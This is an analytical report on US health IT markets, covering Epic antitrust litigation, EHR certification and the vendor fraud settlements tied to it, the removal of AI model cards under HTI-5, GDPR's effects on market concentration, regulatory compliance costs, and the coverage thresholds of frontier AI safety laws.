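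CureIS sells software that connects health insurers' systems. In 2025 it sued Epic in federal court in California, accusing it of restricting access to data and interfering with CureIS's customers. According to WPR, Wisconsin's public broadcaster, the suit also accuses Epic of misappropriating trade secrets and false advertising, and asks the court to order Epic to stop. The Sequoia Project's *CureIS Healthcare, Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation* listed the case as pending in November 2026. *Epic's Two-Front War* (Keeler, 2025) described the gathering of evidence in both private suits as "deadlocked" at the end of 2025.

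The broadest case is in Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Epic in state court in December 2025, alleging that it uses restrictions and fees to keep hospitals from using competitors. According to the attorneys general association NAAG, the state alleges that Epic's databases hold more than 325 million patient records, representing over 90% of US citizens. These figures do not measure market share, because the same person can have records at several hospitals and in other vendors' systems. Texas also makes a claim about parents' access to their children's records, which has little to do with competition between vendors.

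In January 2026 Epic denied all of Texas's allegations and said it would seek dismissal, arguing that the state had not identified any anticompetitive conduct, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pushes back on Texas AG lawsuit*. Epic also argues that hospitals, not Epic, control access to patients' records. The case was still pending in July. Texas could help the private plaintiffs even if its own case fails, because it used its power to demand evidence before suing. According to Keeler, Epic was trying to keep that evidence sealed.

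Federal antitrust officials at the FTC are investigating how Epic grants and withholds access to data, according to two unnamed sources in *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026). The FTC declined to comment, and Epic replied that it leads the industry in data exchange and does not behave anticompetitively. Such investigations often end without a case.

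Epic's best evidence that it shares records is its claim, reported by PYMNTS, that its customers exchange records more than 725 million times a month and that over half of these exchanges are with other vendors' systems. A company that simply refused to connect would be unlikely to reach that volume. But fewer than half of hospitals use Epic, and many other kinds of organization also request records, so a large share of exchanges would be expected to involve other systems. The figures also don't show how many of the records were usable, or whether Epic treats a start-up that competes with one of its products the same as a hospital with different software.

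Epic also has a serious privacy argument for refusing some requests, since a vendor that connected everyone who asked would eventually give patients' records to people with no right to see them. Epic has sued a health information network over alleged misuse of records, and in one of its court cases GuardDog Telehealth admitted improper record sharing, according to Healthcare Dive. Refusals are hard for courts and regulators to judge, however, because vendors will cite privacy whether their reason is good or anticompetitive.

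### Europe's approach

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will require manufacturers to make their EHR systems able to send and receive data in a common European format before they can sell them. The requirement applies from 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from 2031 for scans, laboratory results and discharge reports. Manufacturers will mostly assess their own products and declare that they comply, and national authorities will check products once they are on the market.

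HITECH paid buyers first and tightened the exchange requirements later, when switching had become expensive. The European regulation doesn't pay anyone to buy an EHR, so it shouldn't cause a similar rush to buy. But many European hospitals chose their software long ago, and the common format will be a fixed compliance cost for vendors there too. The format also covers only certain kinds of data, so a European hospital that wants to exchange anything else may still have reason to choose the same vendor as its neighbors.

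## Did certification let the government see how the software worked?

Certification showed the government that a product could perform a list of functions in a demonstration, but much less about how the product worked with real patients. Four vendors later paid settlements over allegations that they had misled the people checking them. In 2025 the program began making vendors disclose how they built and tested their AI tools, but ONC has decided to drop that requirement.

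### How testing worked

Developers chose and paid the private laboratories that tested their products and the private bodies that certified them. For most criteria, the laboratory's staff watched while the developer's employees worked through a published script. To show that a product could keep a medication list, for example, an employee might add a drug for a fictional patient, change the dose and pull up the list again. Automated tools checked things like the format of a care summary.

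This is a sensible way to find out whether a function exists. But developers could read the scripts in advance, and the laboratory saw a copy of the product that the developer had set up. Laboratories and certifiers also competed for developers' business, which gave them some reason to be lenient, though it is hard to say whether any were.

Checks after certification were light. Certifiers had to investigate complaints, and from 2016 they were supposed to inspect a random 2% of certified products each year where they were in use. In September 2017 ONC said it would not enforce the random inspection requirement, and it let developers declare their own compliance with 30 of the 55 test procedures.

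Under rules that followed the 2016 Cures Act, developers must attest twice a year that they meet the program's conditions, according to ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices*. Many must also test their products in real use and publish the results. ONC (then called ASTP/ONC) relied on some of these results in its December 2025 proposal to cut the program, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). It wanted to drop the criterion for merging outside information into a patient's record, and argued that vendors would keep the function because doctors were using it. Epic's customers had merged 66 million medications from outside records, and Meditech's main product had processed 17 million document exchanges with a 99.67% success rate.

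Those figures are good evidence that clinicians use the function, but they don't show whether the merged records were correct. Oracle Health reported that its clinicians added about 491,000 outside medications a month and rejected 2.69 million, or 85% of the total. ONC took this as a sign of active review, but it could equally mean that most of the incoming data was duplicated or useless, and the report gives no way to tell which.

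### The usability reports

A confusing screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong dose, so the 2014 Edition required developers to design certain functions around their users, test them with users and publish a report. Ratwani and colleagues did the best-known check of those reports in *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (JAMA, 2015). They looked for the reports of the 50 vendors with the most meaningful-use customers and found 41.

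All 41 products had passed certification, yet 34% of the reports omitted the required statement of the vendor's design process. The accepted standard for testing was at least 15 participants, but 63% of vendors used fewer, and only 22% had at least 15 participants with clinical backgrounds. No physician took part in 17% of the reports, and two vendors tested the software on their own employees.

The sample size was only a recommendation at the time, so a vendor that tested eight participants had not broken a rule. A vendor could also write a poor report about a good product. But a missing design process is easy to spot, and about a third of the reports the certifiers approved lacked one. The certifiers seem to have checked that each report existed without reading it carefully.

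### The False Claims Act settlements

The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who causes a false claim for federal payment, and it lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Doctors who claimed HITECH payments vouched that their software met the federal criteria, so a vendor that got its certificate dishonestly could be liable for its customers' claims.

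The Justice Department made that argument in four large cases:

| Vendor | Year | Settlement | Allegation about certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | 2017 | $155 million | Typed the 16 drug codes used in the test into its software, instead of building the ability to look up any code |
| Greenway Health | 2019 | $57.25 million | Modified the software it used in the test so that it appeared to use standard clinical terms |
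| Practice Fusion | 2020 | $145 million, including criminal penalties | Hid that its software did not meet the requirement for exporting patient data |
| NextGen Healthcare | 2023 | $31 million | Passed with the help of an add-on built for the test, while the product it sold lacked some required functions |

The eClinicalWorks case is the clearest example of the problem with a published test script. A tester who enters 16 known codes and gets 16 correct answers can't distinguish a working drug database from a list of 16 drugs. Entering a few codes the developer had not seen would have exposed the difference within minutes. The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record what users did or check for drug interactions, which is more serious for patients.

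All four cases were settled, so no court ruled on the allegations about certification. eClinicalWorks, Greenway and NextGen did not admit wrongdoing. All four cases also included allegations of illegal payments, so the settlement totals don't measure the cost of cheating on certification tests alone.

Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, which paid it nearly $1 million to add an alert that prompted doctors to consider pain treatments. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped design the alert. Certification covered whether a product could display such alerts, but nobody checked who had paid for them.

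Four vendors are a small fraction of the hundreds that held certificates, and most vendors may have been honest. But there could easily be other cases that nobody reported, because the certifier had passed both the eClinicalWorks and NextGen products before customers' staff found the problems. The eClinicalWorks case began with a technician who worked for New York City and had seen the software in use at the Rikers Island jail. The NextGen case began with health workers at a prison system in South Dakota.

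### AI from the EHR vendor

Most American hospitals now use predictive tools, and most of those hospitals get at least some of them from their EHR vendor. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., Health Affairs, January 2025) found that 65% of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from their EHR vendor, or about half of all hospitals. More than half of the users had models from third parties, so many used both. Common uses were predicting how an inpatient's condition would change, finding high-risk outpatients and scheduling. ONC later reported that 71% of hospitals used such tools in 2024.

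These tools can perform much worse than their makers report. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic disputed the study's approach and overhauled the model the following year. Hundreds of hospitals had been using the model with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

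ONC responded to this kind of problem with its HTI-1 rule, finalized in December 2023. From January 2025, developers whose certified products came with a predictive tool had to give users a model card, a structured disclosure of how the tool was built and tested and what it was for. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's blog post, describes the card's 31 items, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it was intended for, what data the developer trained it on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

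A card like this would have helped in both cases above. A hospital considering the sepsis model could have asked where the performance figures came from, and a doctor could have looked up who had paid for an alert. But the developer wrote the card, and no laboratory reran the model to check the numbers. A company willing to fake a drug database could presumably fake a card too, although a false written statement would give a customer or prosecutor evidence against it.

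### From 34 cuts to 14

The HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 would have removed more than half of the program's criteria. The final rule of October 2026 is much milder, but it still cuts most of the government's means of seeing how products perform. The details come from trade press coverage, including *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

| | Proposal | Final rule |
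|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left alone | 19 | 39 |
| Privacy and security criteria | Remove all 13 | Keep |
| AI model cards | Remove | Remove |
| Usability testing | Remove | Developer attests instead of running formal tests |
| Real-world testing | Cut back | No annual plans, and results only for certain data connections |

ONC kept the criterion for decision-support tools but deleted the parts about model cards and risk management, so the change counts as a revision and is not among the 14 removals.

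Ratwani and colleagues found that certifiers had accepted usability reports with obvious gaps. The usability change is an odd response, because ONC could have told certifiers to reject such reports. Instead, the developer will only have to state that it has done the work.

### ONC's reasons and California's objections

ONC gave several reasons for dropping the model cards. It wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one. It had earlier predicted that the cards would lead hospitals to choose better models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, but now said these benefits were not appearing. It also pointed out that other companies selling similar AI tools did not have to publish cards, and argued that removing the requirement would encourage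 innovation. President Trump had also ordered agencies to review AI rules that hindered American leadership in the field.

The lack of evidence supports ONC's argument less than it seems to, because ONC made the argument less than a year after the cards first appeared, and hospitals had no duty to report whether anyone used them. A hospital committee that rejects a product after reading its card also has little reason to publish that. The claim that clinicians lacked time came from a letter by the EHR Association, the trade group for the vendors that had to write the cards. However, the $3 billion estimate was little more than a guess, and busy nurses probably do ignore a page about training data.

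California's attorney general answered each of these points. The California Department of Justice (2026) had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in the algorithms they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair and could not see how the vendor had built it. The state also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents called transparency important. It argued that ONC should improve the cards if doctors found them hard to use.

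The state also argued that removing the cards moves a burden from vendors to hospitals. Federal law forbids hospitals to discriminate and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or disability, which the cards help them do. The state gave the example of a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. The double bookings fell more often on poor and marginalized patients.

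California shows convincingly that hospitals need this information. It offers much less evidence that the cards were supplying it, since most of its investigation predates them and almost anyone surveyed will say transparency is important. Neither side had studied what hospitals did with the cards. Spending another year finding out would have been reasonable, particularly since the developers had already paid to build the displays.

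ONC kept to its plan to remove the cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, and some explained that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. ONC replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

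ONC did change its mind about the privacy and security criteria. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that providers feared developers would drop security features to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to demand those features in a contract. The same reasoning applies to model cards. A large academic hospital can insist on seeing a vendor's validation data, but a 25-bed hospital usually has to accept the standard contract.

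The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the result, saying that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and dropped or deferred some proposals it opposed, including the changes to the information-blocking rules. Its statement included no prediction about competition.

### Will fewer criteria mean more competition?

ONC did make such a prediction. Its proposal said that providers "may" have more choices because of lower barriers to entry, but its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), said that competition "will come from reduced barriers to entry". ONC cited no evidence with either statement, and the program's history suggests that any effect on concentration will be small.

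ONC estimates the rule's total savings at $1.55 billion, which is roughly the value of saving $108.1 million every year forever, discounted at 7% a year (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544). *HHS Just Cut 14 Health IT Mandates. Oracle Health Needs the Runway* (Gayed, 2026) gives ONC's count of 466 affected developers with 601 certified products. Gayed's newsletter uses the rule to recommend Oracle's shares, but the figures are ONC's. Dividing the annual savings by the number of developers gives an average of about $232,000 each per year.

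Most of that comes from the revised criteria and from lighter reporting and testing, rather than from removing criteria. ONC expects 13 of the removals to save 172,257 to 278,812 hours a year, worth $24 million to $39 million. That is 370 to 600 hours per developer, or less than a third of one full-time employee's hours.

In the invented example from earlier, a vendor earns a margin of $1,000 a year from each user, so saving $232,000 a year would let it break even with 232 fewer users. That could keep a small vendor of office software in business, and the number of developers did fall when certification became more expensive. So the rule may well slow the decline in vendors. But $232,000 is about 0.005% of Epic's 2023 revenue, and a company that wants to challenge Epic in hospitals needs hundreds of millions of dollars and a customer willing to go first.

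Many of the criteria that ONC proposed to remove were also unlikely barriers to entry. Only 35 of 707 active certifications covered sending records with privacy tags, and 54 covered care plans. These criteria were not keeping anyone out, because products did not have to meet them and more than 90% did not. ONC argued that other criteria covered functions so common that vendors would keep them regardless. If so, customers would expect a new vendor to build those functions too, and the vendor would save only the cost of meeting the federal specification.

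There is even some reason to expect the opposite effect. A certificate is worth more to an unknown company than to Epic, because a hospital that has never heard of a vendor has few other reasons to trust it. A cautious buyer will rely more on reputation when the certificate covers less.

For AI tools, the model-card rule applied to EHR vendors but not to independent companies that sold directly to hospitals. Removing it helps EHR vendors, whose tools already have the advantage of being built into the record. It is hard to know how much this matters, because an independent company could have used an EHR vendor's card to show that its own model was better. But removing a requirement that Epic's smaller AI rivals never faced is poorly suited to promoting competition with Epic.

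### Who checks the tools now

From December 28, evaluating most of these tools falls to the hospitals that use them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts, to demand them again whenever the vendor updates a model, and to record how often staff override an alert. The advice is good for hospitals that have a legal department and a data team to carry it out.

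Many hospitals were not doing this work even before the change. Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with high profit margins, hospitals in larger systems and those that built their own models were the most likely to run the tests. In June 2026, four months before the final rule, HHS leaders said the health care sector wanted the department's help in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

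Small hospitals also have too few cases to evaluate a model well, and neither money nor expertise will fix that. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year and the same sepsis rate as the Michigan study would have about 66 cases. If a model caught a third of them, the hospital could narrow the true detection rate only to between about 22% and 44%, even with a full year of careful records. If one patient in ten belonged to a minority group, the hospital would have six or seven sepsis cases from that group, far too few to test for bias against it. Someone has to pool data from many hospitals, and only the vendor can routinely do so.

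The government can learn a lot about AI tools when it collects records of their use. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained some of the records through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which brought the total to 84%. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. Medicare did not announce any of this, and the public learned of it only through the lawsuit. But officials had the records because they were tracking the tools' decisions about real patients, which EHR certification never required.

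## What happened to market concentration under other compliance rules?

Other compliance rules have also tended to favor large firms, but often by less than critics of regulation suggest. The best-studied case is Europe's data protection law. Market concentration rose among suppliers to websites within days of the deadline, but the increase had mostly disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising.

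The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits what organizations can do with personal data, covers foreign companies that target people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Most of its duties apply to firms of every size. Unlike HITECH, it didn't subsidize purchases, so its effects are easier to attribute to the compliance duties.

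### Websites and their suppliers

A typical commercial website relies on outside vendors to sell its ads, count its visitors and host its videos. The GDPR made it legally riskier for the site to share visitors' data with these vendors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, loaded the homepages of 27,303 popular sites through a French internet connection and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They did this just before the GDPR's compliance deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018.

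In the first week, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4. Large vendors lost a smaller share of their sites than small vendors did, so concentration rose. Concentration is measured here by the HHI, calculated from each vendor's share of all links between sites and vendors.

| Type of vendor | HHI before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
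| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

The overall concentration index rose 17%, but that is only 25 points. The index is very low because it combines companies that don't compete with each other, so the figures for particular services are more meaningful. Concentration in audience measurement rose 239 points in a week, and US agencies would now presume that a merger with the same effect was illegal.

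Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase in concentration. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, even though it also lost sites. Sites that had used both Google's ad platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among all other vendors fell slightly. This counts against the theory that compliance simply favors bigger firms, because medium-sized vendors should then also have gained on small ones.

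The websites made these choices, not their visitors. Concentration rose by 25 points both among sites that used a standard tool to ask visitors for consent and among sites that didn't.

Fear of fines probably explains some of the cuts in vendors. Sites with only a few EU visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue, so a site that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU could lose up to 40% of its EU revenue, compared with 4% for a site that earns all its revenue there.

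Fear of fines is a less certain explanation for why sites kept Google. Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so they were harder to use lawfully than many of their competitors. Sites kept them anyway, perhaps because they brought in more money. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered better compliance, a better product, or both, but they can't tell which from their data.

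### Did the increase last?

By December, the average site had slightly more vendors than before the GDPR, and the overall HHI was back at its starting point. The market for advertising vendors, the type regulators had criticized most, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before.

The GDPR may still have had a lasting effect. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and nobody knows how it would have changed without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group because sites outside the EU also changed their behavior. Their one-week estimate is the most trustworthy, since little else changes in a week, but it is weak evidence about the market's long-run structure.

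Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound. Regulators imposed no penalties on website vendors in 2018 and did not fine sites over their use of cookies until December 2020. Of 30 national authorities, 21 said they lacked resources. Johnson and colleagues therefore looked at two later events that made penalties seem more likely, a revision of the industry's consent system in late 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Sites cut vendors and concentration rose both times, which makes a brief panic a less likely explanation for the 2018 result.

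A newer study, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026), followed 294 publishers for 32 months and compared those subject to the GDPR with a control group outside it. HEC Paris, Miller's business school, reports that the number of trackers fell after a €50 million fine against Google in 2019 and then rebounded. The study counts trackers, not market shares, but the timing fits the idea that firms respond to enforcement and relax their compliance when it stops.

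Reviews of the GDPR mostly agree that it harmed firms, especially small ones. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) drew on 31 studies and concluded that the law modestly improved data protection but reduced startup activity and increased concentration. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) was a little more cautious, describing the evidence of harm to firms as widespread but not universal. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and hurt smaller firms more. An average loss of that size seems unlikely to transform a market, though the smallest firms may have lost much more.

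These reviews often rely on the same few papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) relies on two earlier studies for its claim that the GDPR may have made online advertising more concentrated. It also says the structure of the tracking industry is largely unchanged.

France's data protection regulator, CNIL (2025), says a convincing study needs a policy that has reached its full effect, a credible comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and independent researchers. These conditions are reasonable, although CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has an interest in demanding stronger evidence from critics. Research on the GDPR's first months fails to meet at least the first condition.

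### Phone apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and that the entry of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

The GDPR probably did not cause most of the disappearances. Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the time, on a larger scale than ever before, according to a response from University of Oxford researchers (2022). More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store was also subject to the law but had no similar drop.

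Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and decided that the dates did not match, but the Oxford researchers say that Janßen's team missed this cleanup. The team's other evidence fits either the GDPR or the cleanup as an explanation. In the quarter after the deadline, 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions disappeared, compared with 15.6% of those that didn't, but Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Apps by EU developers disappeared at about the same rate as apps from six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues took this as a sign that the GDPR had affected the whole world, but a worldwide cleanup by Google would be expected to produce the same pattern.

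The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because entry also roughly halved on Apple's store. A maturing app market may explain the fall, but developers also blamed the law. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had already quit, so the true figures could be higher.

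The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of total usage, so their exit did little to concentrate the market. If their users had spread across the remaining apps in proportion to size, the HHI would have risen by about 7%. The new apps that were never launched matter more, since some would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

GDPR seems to have had little effect on the companies that supply tracking software to apps. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how tracking was distributed across apps on the UK version of Google's store. Some of the Oxford critics also worked on that study, but it is still a useful contrast with the websites, which changed their suppliers within days.

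### Compliance costs by firm size

Two attempts to measure compliance costs across the whole American economy disagree about whether small firms bear the heaviest burden.

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning to extract compliance costs from the documents for all significant federal regulations from 1970 to 2018. It found that when these costs rise, small firms lose sales, employees and profits, while large firms gain all three. According to the study's figures, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Attack monopoly power with deregulation* (2023), regulation costs a typical small firm $9,093 per employee and a large one $5,246, and explains 31% to 37% of the increase in market power that followed.

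If this is right, regulation is one of the main reasons large American firms have become more powerful. But causation could also run the other way, because an industry dominated by a few powerful firms may attract more regulation. The Economist Writing Every Day post *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* notes that Singla compared firms within the same state, industry and period. This comparison reduces the problem but doesn't fully remove it.

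Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, calculated the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance tasks. They found that the share is highest at medium-sized firms. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share 47% greater than the smallest firms and 18% greater than the largest. The smallest firms' share is therefore about 20% smaller than the largest firms'.

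Small firms usually pay lower wages, so expressing Singla's figures as a share of wages would make them look even worse off. The different units therefore do not explain the disagreement. A more likely reason is that Singla started from what officials expected rules to cost, while Trebbi and Zhang looked at the work employees do. If a small firm is exempt from a rule or quietly ignores it, no employee spends time on it.

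Trebbi and Zhang's method also leaves out what firms pay outside lawyers and accountants. In a summary of an earlier version, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Small firms probably use outsiders more than that, since a firm with ten employees rarely has a compliance officer. The method can't capture the cost to firms that closed or never opened, either. The very smallest firms may therefore be worse off than the 80 suggests. The finding about medium-sized firms is plausible, though, because they are too big for most exemptions but too small to spread a fixed cost very far.

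### Firms just below a threshold

Exemptions can protect small firms, but they also give firms a reason to stay small. For example, section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires an outside auditor to check a company's internal financial controls. Companies are exempt if their "public float", the value of the shares that outside investors hold, is below $75 million.

Researchers can look for avoidance by counting the companies just below the line. Suppose the general pattern of company sizes predicts 100 companies with floats between $70 million and $75 million, but there are 115. The extra 15 have probably held their floats down to avoid the audit. Economists call this "bunching".

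Dharmapala found that companies near the threshold reduced their floats by about $1.7 million, and inferred a compliance cost of $4 million to $6 million over the long run. That is 5% to 8% of a $75 million float, a serious cost for a company of that size. But the estimate depends heavily on assumptions, because holding down a float also has drawbacks that nobody can observe. The bunching below the threshold was also fairly modest. There was none before the act, most of it occurred between 2003 and 2009, and it had almost disappeared by 2010.

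Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching at several such thresholds and estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. These costs discouraged private companies from listing more than they drove public ones to leave, probably because much of the cost comes upfront. They explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of American public companies, which executives and investors often blame on regulation.

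A sharp threshold makes further growth expensive for companies just below it, including those that might one day challenge the leaders. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends phasing out small firms' relief more slowly as they grow. That should reduce bunching below the threshold, though it would also make the rule more complicated. If every plausible challenger is far below the threshold, the exemption helps them all and distorts very little.

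### When do rules concentrate a market?

A rule is most likely to favor large firms when it imposes the same fixed cost on every firm. Macedoni and Weinberger argue that such a rule hurts all firms directly but helps the survivors by driving out some of their competitors. For the largest firms, they argue, the gain can exceed the cost. A tax on each unit sold does not give large firms this advantage.

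Their evidence comes from more than 20,000 lobbying reports by American firms. A firm that outsells three-quarters of the others is about 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than one that outsells only a quarter of them. For example, Philip Morris backed federal regulation of tobacco in 2009 while smaller cigarette makers fought it. Industries where regulation increased also tended to become more concentrated. More firms closed in those industries, and small firms accounted for all of the increase. Macedoni and Weinberger accept that this doesn't prove regulation was the cause. A firm's support for a rule is also evidence only of what the firm expects to gain.

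Customers can concentrate a market even if every supplier can afford to comply, as the websites did when they dropped small vendors. In 2018, websites had no widely used certificate showing whether an unfamiliar vendor was safe, so it was sensible for them to rely on famous names. Certification was a flawed test, but it gave hospitals some of that assurance about small EHR vendors. A rule that makes customers responsible for their suppliers, without giving them a cheap way to check those suppliers, is therefore likely to favor well-known ones.

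Some rules create new markets, and these can become less concentrated. The GDPR led many websites to buy software that asks visitors for consent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) followed 11,819 websites in countries covered by the law and found that the number of suppliers rose from fewer than 20 before the GDPR to 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the market but quickly lost share to newcomers, including Cookiebot, which had 16.1% by the end of 2020.

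The consent study is a better guide here than Johnson and colleagues' figures, which seem to contradict it. Their HHI for privacy vendors rose from 3,825 to 5,985 by the end of 2018, but they had classified vendors before the GDPR, so the index left out the new entrants. The pattern in the consent study resembles the early years of HITECH, when new demand attracted hundreds of EHR vendors.

There is also some evidence that the GDPR made social media in the EU less concentrated, with the largest companies losing the most. However, the estimated effect starts in 2015, three years before the law applied, and is very weak after 2020. Companies may have been preparing for the law, but a decline that began so early could easily have had another cause.

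## Which AI developers do safety and transparency laws cover, and what does compliance cost?

The main duties in California's and New York's AI safety laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, probably fewer than 20 companies worldwide. EHR certification, by comparison, affects 466 developers. A company that builds products on someone else's AI model generally has no duties under either law. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what compliance costs a large AI developer, but the duties so far are mostly to write documents and report incidents, which should cost little compared with training a model.

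### Computing power and revenue

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, effective January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, such as additions and multiplications, including those used in later fine-tuning. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI legislation, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. Real training runs waste much of a chip's capacity. At 40% efficiency and an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Chips keep getting faster, so the cost of reaching the threshold will fall and the law will cover more companies unless the state raises it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the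 definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to make the changes.

Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and has a few light duties. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model seems to be neither, because the definition covers only developers that use the threshold amount of computing power themselves.

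The revenue test measures sales rather than resources, so a lab that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing counts as small, even if its model is as capable as anyone's. The legislature apparently recognized this limitation, since it wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it might need to legislate again.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same two thresholds as California's law. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by their spending on computing, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul complained at the time that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*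 (2026). Lawmakers agreed to align it with California's law, and Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's legislature also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers more developers. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although a provider can contest this. It has no revenue threshold, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the full set of duties. These rules have applied since August 2025, and since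 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ for systemic-risk duties |
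| Revenue for full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing | Publish summaries of own risk assessments | Publish summaries of own risk assessments | Must evaluate the model, including adversarial tests |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | "Without undue delay" |
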